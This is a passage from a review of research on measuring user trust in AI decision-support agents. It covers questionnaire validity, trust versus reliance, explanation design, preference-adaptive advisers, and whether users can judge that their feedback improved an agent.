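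Some studies may not measure trust. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that many experiments left out parts of the usual definition of trust, which requires vulnerability and positive expectations. They recommend giving participants something to lose. If nothing depends on a participant's decision, a high score might reflect only a good impression of the software.

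### Trust and distrust as separate factors

Jian's team assumed that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested this with 1,485 people. Each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other failed. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car approached a crosswalk apparently without slowing for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale and a newer eight-item scale.

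The researchers then used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying traits are needed to explain the correlations between answers. A single trait explained the Jian scale poorly. The one-factor model scored 0.157 on an index of misfit (RMSEA) for which values below 0.06 count as good. Separating trust from distrust and dropping two weak statements ("I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI") lowered this to 0.110, still above the cutoff. These changes also raised another index, for which values of at least 0.95 count as good, from 0.887 to 0.961. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.67, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, but there were many exceptions.

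Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against combining the answers into one score. An operator might trust the alarm adviser on routine alarms and distrust it on rare ones, while a new operator has no opinion. Both could get a middling combined score, although only the first has learned anything about the adviser. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) likewise re-analysed earlier trust data with a two-factor model.

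The two factors could also be a product of the wording. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found the same split but could not rule out that it arose because the distrust statements are reverse-scored. The paper kept the overall score, citing its high internal consistency. The correlations with mood give some support to a real distinction. In the video experiment, distrust correlated much more strongly with negative feelings (0.46) than with positive ones (−0.14). But people in a bad mood may be more likely to agree with negatively worded statements anyway. Scharowski and colleagues do not regard the question as settled, and reporting both scores avoids having to choose.

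The videos had a large effect on the scores. Average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 1.78 for the bad one, and 4.13 for the good car and 1.86 for the bad one. The newer eight-item scale fit a one-factor model well and also distinguished good systems from bad. These results show that people's answers respond to failures they can plainly see. A base agent and its fine-tuned version usually differ much less, and a user may not notice the difference. The team cautions that the Jian scale measures something accurately, but that this may be a related construct, such as perceived trustworthiness, rather than trust.

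### Reported trust and reliance on advice

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often confuse trust with reliance. Their examples come from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. One team defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that certain explanations increased it. Another measured trust with a questionnaire and found that explanations made no difference. These results need not conflict, because the first team measured reliance and the second measured trust.

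People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but their reliance also depends on their workload, their self-confidence and the risk of the task. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the two are related in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, participants looked at grades and background data and decided whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome and was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Participants did not learn whether their decisions were correct until the end of the study.

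The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately (one step), while others made their own decision first, then saw the prediction and could revise their decision (two steps). About half the participants in each workflow also got an explanation highlighting the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. After the last case, everyone rated their trust on a modified version of an established questionnaire.

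Trust scores correlated at only 0.25 with the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matched the AI's prediction. This means that differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust also correlated at 0.25 with the switch rate, how often people in the two-step version adopted the AI's prediction after first disagreeing with it. The team concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct.

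The weak correlation may be partly due to the short test. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI in each case, luck alone would produce agreement rates with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points over 15 cases. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points, so participants probably had few lasting differences in reliance for any questionnaire to predict. A longer test might find a stronger correlation. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone whose own first choice matches the AI's in 12 of 15 cases reaches 80% agreement without following any advice.

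The group results are less exposed to this problem because they average over many people. People in the two-step version accepted wrong predictions significantly more often, whether or not they saw explanations. In the team's statistical model, their odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high. But their trust ratings did not follow the same pattern:

| Average trust (1–5) | One step | Two steps |
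|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |

A designer who wanted to offer explanations and looked only at trust would choose the two-step version, even though it led people to accept more bad advice. People who felt they knew the domain well reported more trust, but they did not rely on the AI significantly more.

Spillner and colleagues expected the opposite effect on reliance because Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that deciding first reduced overreliance. The reason for the conflict is unclear. The newer study shows that a change in the interface can affect trust and reliance differently. It does not show that two-step designs are harmful in general, since the stakes were imaginary and each participant saw only four wrong predictions.

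### Preferred explanations and missed errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared trust with the quality of people's decisions in two earlier experiments. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and it was right about 75% of the time. It explained its judgments for half the photographs by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four plates it had identified as similar.

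One experiment used a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the real one. The 183 participants already knew the fat content and only had to predict what the AI would decide. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates than when it showed ingredient lists (3.55 versus 3.40 out of 5), and 62% said they would prefer to use the version with similar plates. Their predictions were equally accurate with both versions.

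In the other experiment, people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 102 participants, 65 received advice with explanations. This time they trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs of similar plates (3.68 versus 3.44), and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the plates. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could spot the mistake by comparing the photographs. When the AI was right, accuracy was similar (81% with the lists and 78% with the plates). The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

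The proxy task therefore predicted the wrong favourite, and on the real task participants put more trust in the explanation that was worse for catching errors. The difference barely affected overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

Higher trust sometimes accompanied better performance. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who got advice without an explanation (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). But when the two kinds of explanation were compared with each other, trust ratings and performance diverged on the cases where the AI was wrong, which is a serious limitation for anyone using ratings to assess safety.

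Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the pattern. The proxy task forced people to study the explanations, whereas on the real task they could accept the advice without checking it. In a follow-up study that fits this account, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had on the proxy task. Describing their reasoning may have made them pay closer attention. So how evaluators observe people can change which agent those people prefer.

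Later research suggests that the mismatch is not specific to food photographs. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate user trust, found discrepancies between questionnaires and behaviour in several studies. Spillner and colleagues estimate the correlation and provide evidence that the effect of explanations on trust depends on the workflow. Both experiments used simulated AI systems and mostly lay participants, so they do not show how experts would behave with an adviser they use every day.

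### Intentions to rely and correct reliance

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* provides the strongest evidence in favour of trust questionnaires. In its first two studies, each with 270 participants, people read short descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The researchers varied how well the system performed in one study and how honestly or fairly it operated in the other. Scores on the full Jian scale were higher for the better system in every comparison, by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The short scale, the S-TIAS, also detected both kinds of difference in later studies of 182 and 180 people.

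The scores also predicted what people said they would do, as measured by their ratings of statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained over 70% of the variation in these intentions. The S-TIAS did about as well as the full scale. These results are evidence that trust scores are related to reliance, and a good reason to keep using the questionnaires.

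The correlations between trust ratings and stated intentions are weaker evidence about behaviour. The same people rated their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other on similar seven-point scales, which tends to raise correlations. The three statements of the S-TIAS were also chosen partly for their agreement with stated intentions. The later studies tested the choice on new people but measured intentions again. The authors acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend and call for tests with actual behaviour.

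Correct reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, case by case, and people can carry out an intention to follow an adviser without doing this. Suppose the alarm adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One operator follows exactly those 80. Another also follows 80, but 16 of them are wrong, and she rejects 16 good ones. Both could truthfully say beforehand that they would usually follow the adviser, and both would have an agreement rate of 80%, but only the first could tell the adviser's mistakes from its sound advice.

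To measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately, researchers have to record individual decisions and compare them with the right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that did so. Ten measured whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Another ten considered only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, to separate people who used the advice from people who already agreed with it. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse.

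These approaches can classify the same event differently. If an operator already plans to start with the coolant alarm and the adviser correctly recommends it, the first approach counts this as appropriate reliance, while the second excludes it because the advice didn't change the operator's plan. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use. Twenty of the 22 experiments also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence or trust, but the reviewers conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A user can report high trust in a system just because it often agrees with them.

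In most of the experiments, people decided before seeing the advice, because researchers otherwise cannot tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Spillner and colleagues found that this two-step procedure made people accept more wrong advice. An agent tested this way may therefore seem to cause more or less overreliance than it would in a control room where its recommendation appears immediately. Spillner and colleagues recommend evaluating a decision aid in the workflow in which people will use it, and using the two-step procedure mainly to learn how people's judgement complements the AI's.

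## What user ratings are good evidence for

Some goals for a decision-support agent concern the user's own experience or preferences. If an alarm adviser is meant to make night shifts in the control room less exhausting, the operator knows better than anyone whether it does. The same is true of comfort, of how much risk a person would accept to save time, and of whether they want to keep using the agent. Users have to estimate how reliable an agent is, but they can report effort from what they have just experienced. So the most dependable rating in the NASA simulation may be the one for workload, which was unfavorable to fine-tuning.

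Users' attitudes also affect outcomes, because an adviser can improve only the decisions that people let it influence. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, gives an example in which people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People gained 14 points by using the AI, but fell 4 points short of the AI alone because they were not very good at deciding when to overrule it. Low ratings can be a sign that users may ignore an agent, although they don't show whether users would be wrong to do so.

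An adviser also takes up its user's attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for AI assistants to electricity-grid operators that limited how often the assistants could interrupt. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. The operator could hold at most three units and regained 1.5 per day. If the grid then failed, an alarm earned points only if it had come between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand. The organisers chose these numbers and simulated the operator. Ratings from real operators would be a sensible way to set the numbers, since operators know how disruptive an alarm is.

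### An adviser that learns the user's own trade-off

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested an agent on a task where the right advice depends partly on what the user wants. Participants guided a simulated soldier through a town, searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and the agent recommended going straight in or first sending an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds to deploy. If the soldier went in without the robot and a gunman was inside, the soldier lost 5 points of health. No outside standard fixes how much health a minute is worth, so before each mission participants set a slider to show how they weighed health against time.

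The researchers compared three strategies:

- The *non-learner* assumed that the person shared its own fixed weights for health and time.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the person's weights, but used them only to predict the person's choices and trust. Its recommendations still followed its own weights.
- The *adaptive learner* estimated the person's weights and adopted them as its own.

Both learners updated their estimates after every choice. They assumed that a person accepts a recommendation with probability

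t + (1 − t)q

where t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would choose that action unprompted. Take someone with a trust of 0.4 who rejects advice to go straight in. If people who care mostly about health would go straight in 20% of the time, they reject the advice with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If people in a hurry would go in 70% of the time, they reject it with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The rejection therefore multiplies the odds that this person cares mostly about health by about 2.7.

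In one experiment, the agent began with no information about what people wanted. Each of the 24 participants completed three missions, one with each of three strategies, without knowing which strategy was in use.

| Average over 24 participants | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust questionnaire afterwards (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
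| Choices that matched the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (higher is better) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The strategies differed significantly on every measure except team performance. Learning what people wanted barely raised trust unless the agent also changed its advice.

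The performance score used each participant's own weights. Someone who put 70% of the weight on health, and finished with 60% of the health and 20% of the time left, would score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. Participants felt they performed better with the adaptive learner, and their average score was 5.7 points higher than with the non-learner. But scores varied so much that 24 people are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. Bhat and Shi describe performance as unchanged, although the data also fit a modest improvement.

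Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* why performance changed so little. Participants could usually see enough to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same way whatever the agent recommended. The adaptive learner came to recommend what they were going to do anyway. The higher trust is therefore weak evidence that the agent improved anyone's decisions, but good evidence that it matched people's priorities. The lower workload and frustration that came with the higher trust are benefits in themselves.

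Personalising did not help when the agent had a good starting point. In a second experiment, with 30 people, the agent began with weights estimated from earlier participants' choices. Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner, 0.71 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.72 for the adaptive learner. People intended to rely on the adaptive learner significantly less than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34), perhaps because its small adjustments made it harder to predict. Trust was also slightly higher with a good default than with learning from scratch in the other experiment, though the participants were different. All the participants were students at one university, and such a default would probably fit a more varied group less well.

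The size of the risk may matter too. Bhat and colleagues simulated users with different priorities and found that a mismatch with the agent reduced their trust in it much more when 70% of sites held a threat than when 30% did. But the simulated users gained trust whenever the advice turned out well by their own weights, so the link between alignment and trust is partly built into the model. The human results in the same chapter can't test the effect of risk, because they come from the 24 participants above, who all faced threats at 23 of the 40 sites. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an earlier version with 12 students, also found the highest trust in the adaptive learner. The team was still collecting data then, so those 12 may be among the 24.

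The participants' slider settings could define success because the game's outcome affected nobody else. In a chemical plant, an operator's preference for speed doesn't settle how much risk people living nearby should bear.

### Partners people want to keep

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play had been trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

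The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot to the learned partner on nearly every question. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well. Ratings of how the team had played correlated with the score at only about 0.28, and ratings of the partner's own play did not correlate with it significantly. The ratings were therefore a poor measure of performance, but much better evidence of what it was like to work with each partner, which matters in a game where players have to work out what every hint means.

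The same group repeated the exercise with 241 people and eight partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final score was again only a weak predictor of preference. Better predictors included how varied the partner's actions were and how often it made moves that were obviously good or bad given its information, such as playing a card that was certain to fit or discarding one that was certain to be playable. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, developed using data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

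Preference and performance can also agree. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners. The best one averaged 476 points, and the others averaged 370 and 356. Of the 66 people, 48 ranked the best partner first, though the other 18 preferred a partner with a lower average score. A lead of nearly 30% is probably easier to notice than the small or non-existent differences in the first Hanabi study.

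*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) investigated where such preferences come from. Its 501 participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins for money. Under the standard rules, a player gains one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The researchers trained selfish and cooperative agents, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing about half of its moves.

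In the first two studies, people played with all four agents, rated how warm and competent each one seemed, and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. This choice is stronger evidence than a stated preference because it determined how they played the next round. Perceived warmth and competence predicted the choice better than the participant's score did. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the ratings reached 0.24 and the score 0.10.

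Warmth accounted for the effect. Perceived competence had no significant influence on whether people stayed, and in the first two studies people tended to prefer the partner who seemed less competent, which the researchers did not expect. The preference may arise because a skilful selfish partner in Coins can hurt the other player's score, and some participants admitted taking coins from agents that were easy to exploit. An adviser isn't normally competing with its user, so a preference for incompetence may not carry over to decision support. Evaluators can still use the same method, letting people continue with or without the agent and recording what they do. McKee and colleagues found that stated preferences and actual choices followed much the same pattern, which supports using ratings as an easier way to measure willingness to continue.

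### Judging behaviour against a written specification

Ratings can also be good evidence about the agent itself if raters have a definite standard to apply. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, used a language model to turn written instructions into reward functions for training agents. They compared a "flat" reward, which depends only on the current state and action, with a hierarchical one that also depends on the agent's current and previous subtasks.

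In one simulation, a robot delivered food and medical kits after a disaster. Its instructions were to finish delivering one type of supply before starting on the other, and to avoid danger zones while carrying anything. In another, an agent making a salad had to chop the ingredients in a set order. Raters watched videos of the agents, without knowing how the researchers had trained them, and scored how well each one followed its instructions from 1 to 5. Agents trained with the hierarchical reward averaged 4.76 on delivering one type at a time, while those trained with the flat reward averaged 2.42. The averages for chopping order were 4.47 and 1.70.

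Because the instructions were explicit, the researchers could also use code to check compliance. The table shows the share of trained policies that passed each check.

| Instruction | Reward | Full compliance according to the code | Full marks from every rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supply type at a time | Flat | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Avoid danger zones | Flat | 62.5% | 50.0% |
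| | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Chopping order | Flat | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| | Hierarchical | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The same method scored best with both the raters and the code on all three instructions. The raters were sometimes stricter than the code, but a single doubtful rater was enough to keep a policy from getting full marks.

"The AI works reliably" sets no standard for judging the agent, so two people who saw identical behaviour can reasonably disagree. Whether a robot delivered all the food before touching a medical kit is a matter of fact. If raters disagree about it, one of them has made a mistake or the instruction is ambiguous, and researchers can find out which. They can also test whether raters are qualified to answer. Qian and colleagues asked people about the instructions before the videos and about the events in each video afterwards, and kept usable data from 30 of the 40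 people they recruited. In the NASA simulation, a comparable question would have been whether the agent took over the gauges when they needed attention. Such ratings establish only that an agent followed its instructions, so researchers still have to show that following them helps.

Specific questions may also help when code cannot check the answers. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people hold 155 conversations with five health-coaching agents about problems the participants chose, such as poor sleep. Experts and a language model then rated the transcripts. The model's agreement with users was 0.41 on whether the coach had helped set specific, measurable goals, and between 0.16 and 0.26 on usability, rapport and motivation (values above 0.4 count as fair). The experts, however, agreed with users slightly more on usability (0.52) than on goals (0.48).

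Users are well placed to judge whether a coach understood what they wanted. But their satisfaction was not significantly related to how well the coach set goals, and it was impossible to tell from a 90-minute session whether anyone slept better afterwards.

### When a rating is informative

Raters need to be able to observe the behaviour they are rating. The people who judged the delivery robot could replay each video, whereas someone tracking a target in the NASA simulation could easily miss a drifting gauge. Even seeing every outcome is not always enough. When Bhat and colleagues simulated a very cautious agent advising an equally cautious person, trust was generally low even though their priorities matched. The agent recommended what was best on average, but the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so using the armoured robot looked like a waste of time whenever a site was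 empty.

Users also need to know the agent's goal. An operator who thinks the alarm adviser should keep interruptions to a minimum will rate it lower for giving a warning that its designers wanted. Researchers can state the goal and check that people understand it, as Qian and colleagues did, or ask people for their own priorities, as Bhat and Shi did.

Ratings are better evidence when users have experience of typical cases, because one good or bad result can sway the whole rating. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants played 21 games with an AI teammate. Those who won rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 on average, and those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. Better teamwork may have produced some of the wins, but people can't tell from one result whether they had a good partner or a lucky game. Likewise, an operator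 who has worked only quiet shifts with the adviser has no basis for rating how it would perform in an emergency.

Raters should have no stake in how the agent is rated, although a stake in the task is useful. The players of Coins earned money for their points, so they had a reason to choose the partner they really wanted. An operator whose manager bought the adviser, or whose own feedback trained it, has a reason to praise it regardless of how it performs. Hiding which agent is which, as in the first Hanabi study, reduces this pressure. The problem can affect even ratings of workload and comfort, which people are otherwise best placed to give, because operators may understate the strain if they think admitting it will count against them.

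## Whether users can tell that their feedback improved the agent

An operator whose corrections were used to train the alarm adviser has a stake in the new version but will find it hard to compare with the old one. Whether the corrections helped depends on how the old and new policies would handle every situation that can arise in the plant, and the operator has seen each policy in only a few of them. Several experiments have compared what users believed about a change in an agent with what had really changed, including some in which nothing had.

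### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent and then decide whether to keep the result. The agent moved around a board of squares containing coloured balls, lava and an exit. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants saw these values, so they all had the same standard for a good game.

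After a tutorial and three practice games, each participant watched the agent play a board, picked out the moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The software then produced a new policy. Participants went through this cycle five times.

The new policies came from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance, not from fine-tuning. Each had different priorities, such as a heavier or lighter penalty for lava. After each round, the software compared the policies close to the current one and picked whichever matched the most corrections so far. The corrections could therefore only select among these existing policies. Because the policies were fixed, the researchers could score every one on the same 18 boards and know whether an update had really helped.

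They recruited 308 people and analysed 280, leaving out those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. What participants saw after each update depended on their group:

- *No demonstration* (69 people): the software announced an update and switched to the new policy automatically.
- *Same board* (62 people): the old and new policies played side by side on the board the person had just corrected.
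- *Random board* (76 people): the two policies played on a board drawn at random from the 18.
- *Salient contrast* (73 people): the two policies played on a board chosen to make the difference between their scores as large as possible.

Everyone who saw a demonstration then chose which policy to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent better or worse.

The automatic updates give an idea of how often accepting an update was the right choice. The new policy scored higher on the board the person had corrected in 74% of comparisons, but it had a higher average over all 18 boards in only 65%. So at least 9% of updates helped on the corrected board without helping overall, and someone who accepted every update would have been wrong about a third of the time.

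The table compares the two most informative groups. It counts an update as harmful if it failed to raise the agent's score.

| Measure | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the update was harmful over the 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct choices when the update helped on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Rating of the final agent's skill (1–7, where 4 means equal to the participant's) | 3.13 | 3.64 |
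| Satisfaction with the explanations | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| "The explanations helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People who saw the corrected board again kept 58% of the harmful updates, slightly more than the 50% they would have kept by chance. Those who saw the salient contrast kept only 27%. Their final agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 with automatic updates.

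At the end, participants chose whether to play one more game themselves or let the agent play it for them, with a cash bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group let the agent play most often, although the difference was statistically significant only against the random-board group. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who didn't, as we would expect if their trust was calibrated.

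The significance tests on people's choices overstate the evidence because they treat every decision as independent, although each person made up to five. With 62 people in one group and 73 in the other, the U statistic could be at most 4,526 if each person counted once, but the published value for overall accuracy is 24,771. The result for harmful updates probably still holds. The gap is 31 percentage points, based on roughly 200 decisions, and it would still exceed three standard errors if the repeated decisions doubled the variance.

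### Why replaying the familiar case misleads

The software picked each new policy because it agreed with the person's corrections, so the policy was most likely to look good when replayed on the corrected board. Suppose an operator corrects the alarm adviser for neglecting a coolant alarm on Tuesday night, and the new version puts the coolant first. A replay of Tuesday night will look better, but it won't show whether the new version now puts the coolant first every time and so does worse on nights when the tank is more urgent.

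Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The 42% figure doesn't establish this by itself, because a careful person without that tendency would also keep a harmful update if it happened to do well on the replayed board. People in the same-board group were very good at recognising improvements on the board in front of them. Counting how often people keep an update after watching it lose would test the explanation more directly.

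Satisfaction scores did not reveal the problem. The average scores of the three groups that saw demonstrations did not differ significantly, and the same-board group agreed most strongly that the explanations had shown the effect of their feedback. That answer is reasonable, since their display did show the effect more directly, but they needed different information to decide whether to keep the update. Ratings of the agent itself were more informative, since people rated it higher after the salient contrast than after the same board or no demonstration.

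The salient contrast also has a limitation, because the software needs the true score of both policies to find the right board. The researchers had defined that score for the game, but the developers of a real adviser may be asking users for feedback because they don't have one. They could instead look for situations in which the two policies recommend different actions, which requires no score, but users would then have to work out which recommendation was better.

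A single extreme case can also mislead. If a new policy gains 1 point on 17 boards and loses 5 on the last, its average rises by two thirds of a point, but the salient contrast would show only the loss. To judge the average, a user also needs to see ordinary cases, though the extreme case may well be more useful for judging safety.

### Correcting errors and losing trust

Giving feedback can also make people think less of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand, with mistakes on 18 of the photographs, and presented the boxes as the work of a computer system.

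Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this more believable. The corrections did not actually affect accuracy, which rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

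People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, regardless of how its accuracy was changing. Both effects were small, with corrections accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. The trust score averaged responses to three statements, including "The system performs reliably".

Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Compared with those who saw accuracy stay constant, those who saw it rise rated the change almost 1.4 standard deviations more favourably, and those who saw it fall rated it about half a standard deviation less favourably. But the direction of change had no significant effect on final trust, so trust was not clearly higher in a system that had just scored 90% than in one that had just scored 70%. This is some evidence against the idea that the fine-tuned agent in the NASA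 simulation got good questionnaire ratings because it performed well at the end.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. Corrections also took more effort, which could have annoyed participants. A third possibility is that participants expected more from the system after hearing about the updates and were then disappointed. The experiment could not separate these possibilities.

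The team examined the role of the announcement in a longer paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). Its first experiment used the same photographs with 107 people and kept the system's accuracy at 80% throughout. The researchers independently varied whether people corrected the boxes or only marked results as right or wrong, and whether they were told that the system was learning from them.

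The announcement did not significantly affect anything the researchers measured. People who heard it tended to believe it, and on average rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at 4.71 out of 7. Correcting the boxes had only a weak effect. It made people significantly more negative about how the system had changed but did not significantly affect trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy just missed the usual threshold for significance.

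The paper's abstract nevertheless states that corrective feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. That result comes from the 2020 experiment. The newer experiment can't show what happens when a system improves, because accuracy never changed in it. Two of its four groups also reuse data from 2020, so it isn't a fully independent replication. Together, the photograph experiments provide moderate evidence that correcting obvious errors makes people judge a system more harshly.

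### Feedback on matters of opinion

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper replaced the photographs with passages from textbooks. A simple program classified each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its decision. Some participants gave the program no feedback, some corrected its classifications and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose their own five words. The program was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from the feedback, although the researchers told the feedback groups that it did.

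The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, either among 144 online workers or among 94 university students. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who choose the important words feel they are teaching the program how they think, while people who correct a box around a face feel they are fixing a faulty machine's mistakes.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The difference could equally be due to the text program explaining its decisions, which the face detector did not do. The text task was also only partly a matter of opinion, because every passage came from one kind of textbook or the other. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment. The absence of a significant drop also does not prove that there was no drop, especially since the first experiment in the same paper found no significant drop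 in trust for photographs either.

In both text experiments, people in every group thought the program was becoming more accurate when it wasn't. In the photograph experiment with constant accuracy, they thought the system was getting worse. The students saw the passages in different orders, so the order of easy and hard passages can't explain their result.

These imagined changes are a problem for any study that collects ratings before and after an update. If operators rate the alarm adviser on Monday, the developers fine-tune it overnight, and the ratings are higher by Friday, they may have risen only because the operators got used to how the adviser works. Comparing these ratings with those of a group that used an unchanged adviser for the same week would help show whether this happened.

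### Believing in an update and distrusting the agent

The tendency to assume improvement is compatible with the loss of trust after correcting errors, because an operator can believe that the latest update helped and still think poorly of the adviser. Solomon and colleagues asked whether a new policy was better than the old one. Honeycutt and colleagues mainly asked how good a system was, and compared people who had corrected it with people who had not.

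The gridworld participants seem to have done something like this. On average, they rated the final agent less skilled than themselves, even though people in the same-board group had kept most of the harmful updates. Their low ratings may not reflect bias, because the researchers had deliberately made the agent's mistakes easy to spot.

The experiments also gave people very different evidence. In the 2020 photograph experiment, participants saw 30 results in each round, could tell at a glance which were wrong, and noticed when accuracy rose or fell by 10 points a round. In the gridworld experiment, participants saw each pair of policies play only one board and had to guess how they would do on other boards. People can apparently tell whether a system has improved or worsened when they see enough representative cases with clear answers, but users of decision support rarely see such cases.

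The two tendencies will not necessarily cancel out, because their sizes depend on the task, on how much correcting people do and on what they see afterwards. If only the users of the fine-tuned agent have given feedback, the difference between their ratings and those of the base agent's users reflects both the new policy and the effect of having given feedback. The comparison is fairer if both groups do the same correcting.

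### When people only think an AI is helping

Patients may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient because they expect it to work. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) looked for a similar effect in software. Participants rearranged letters into words, and some believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, although no AI was present and nothing was adjusted.

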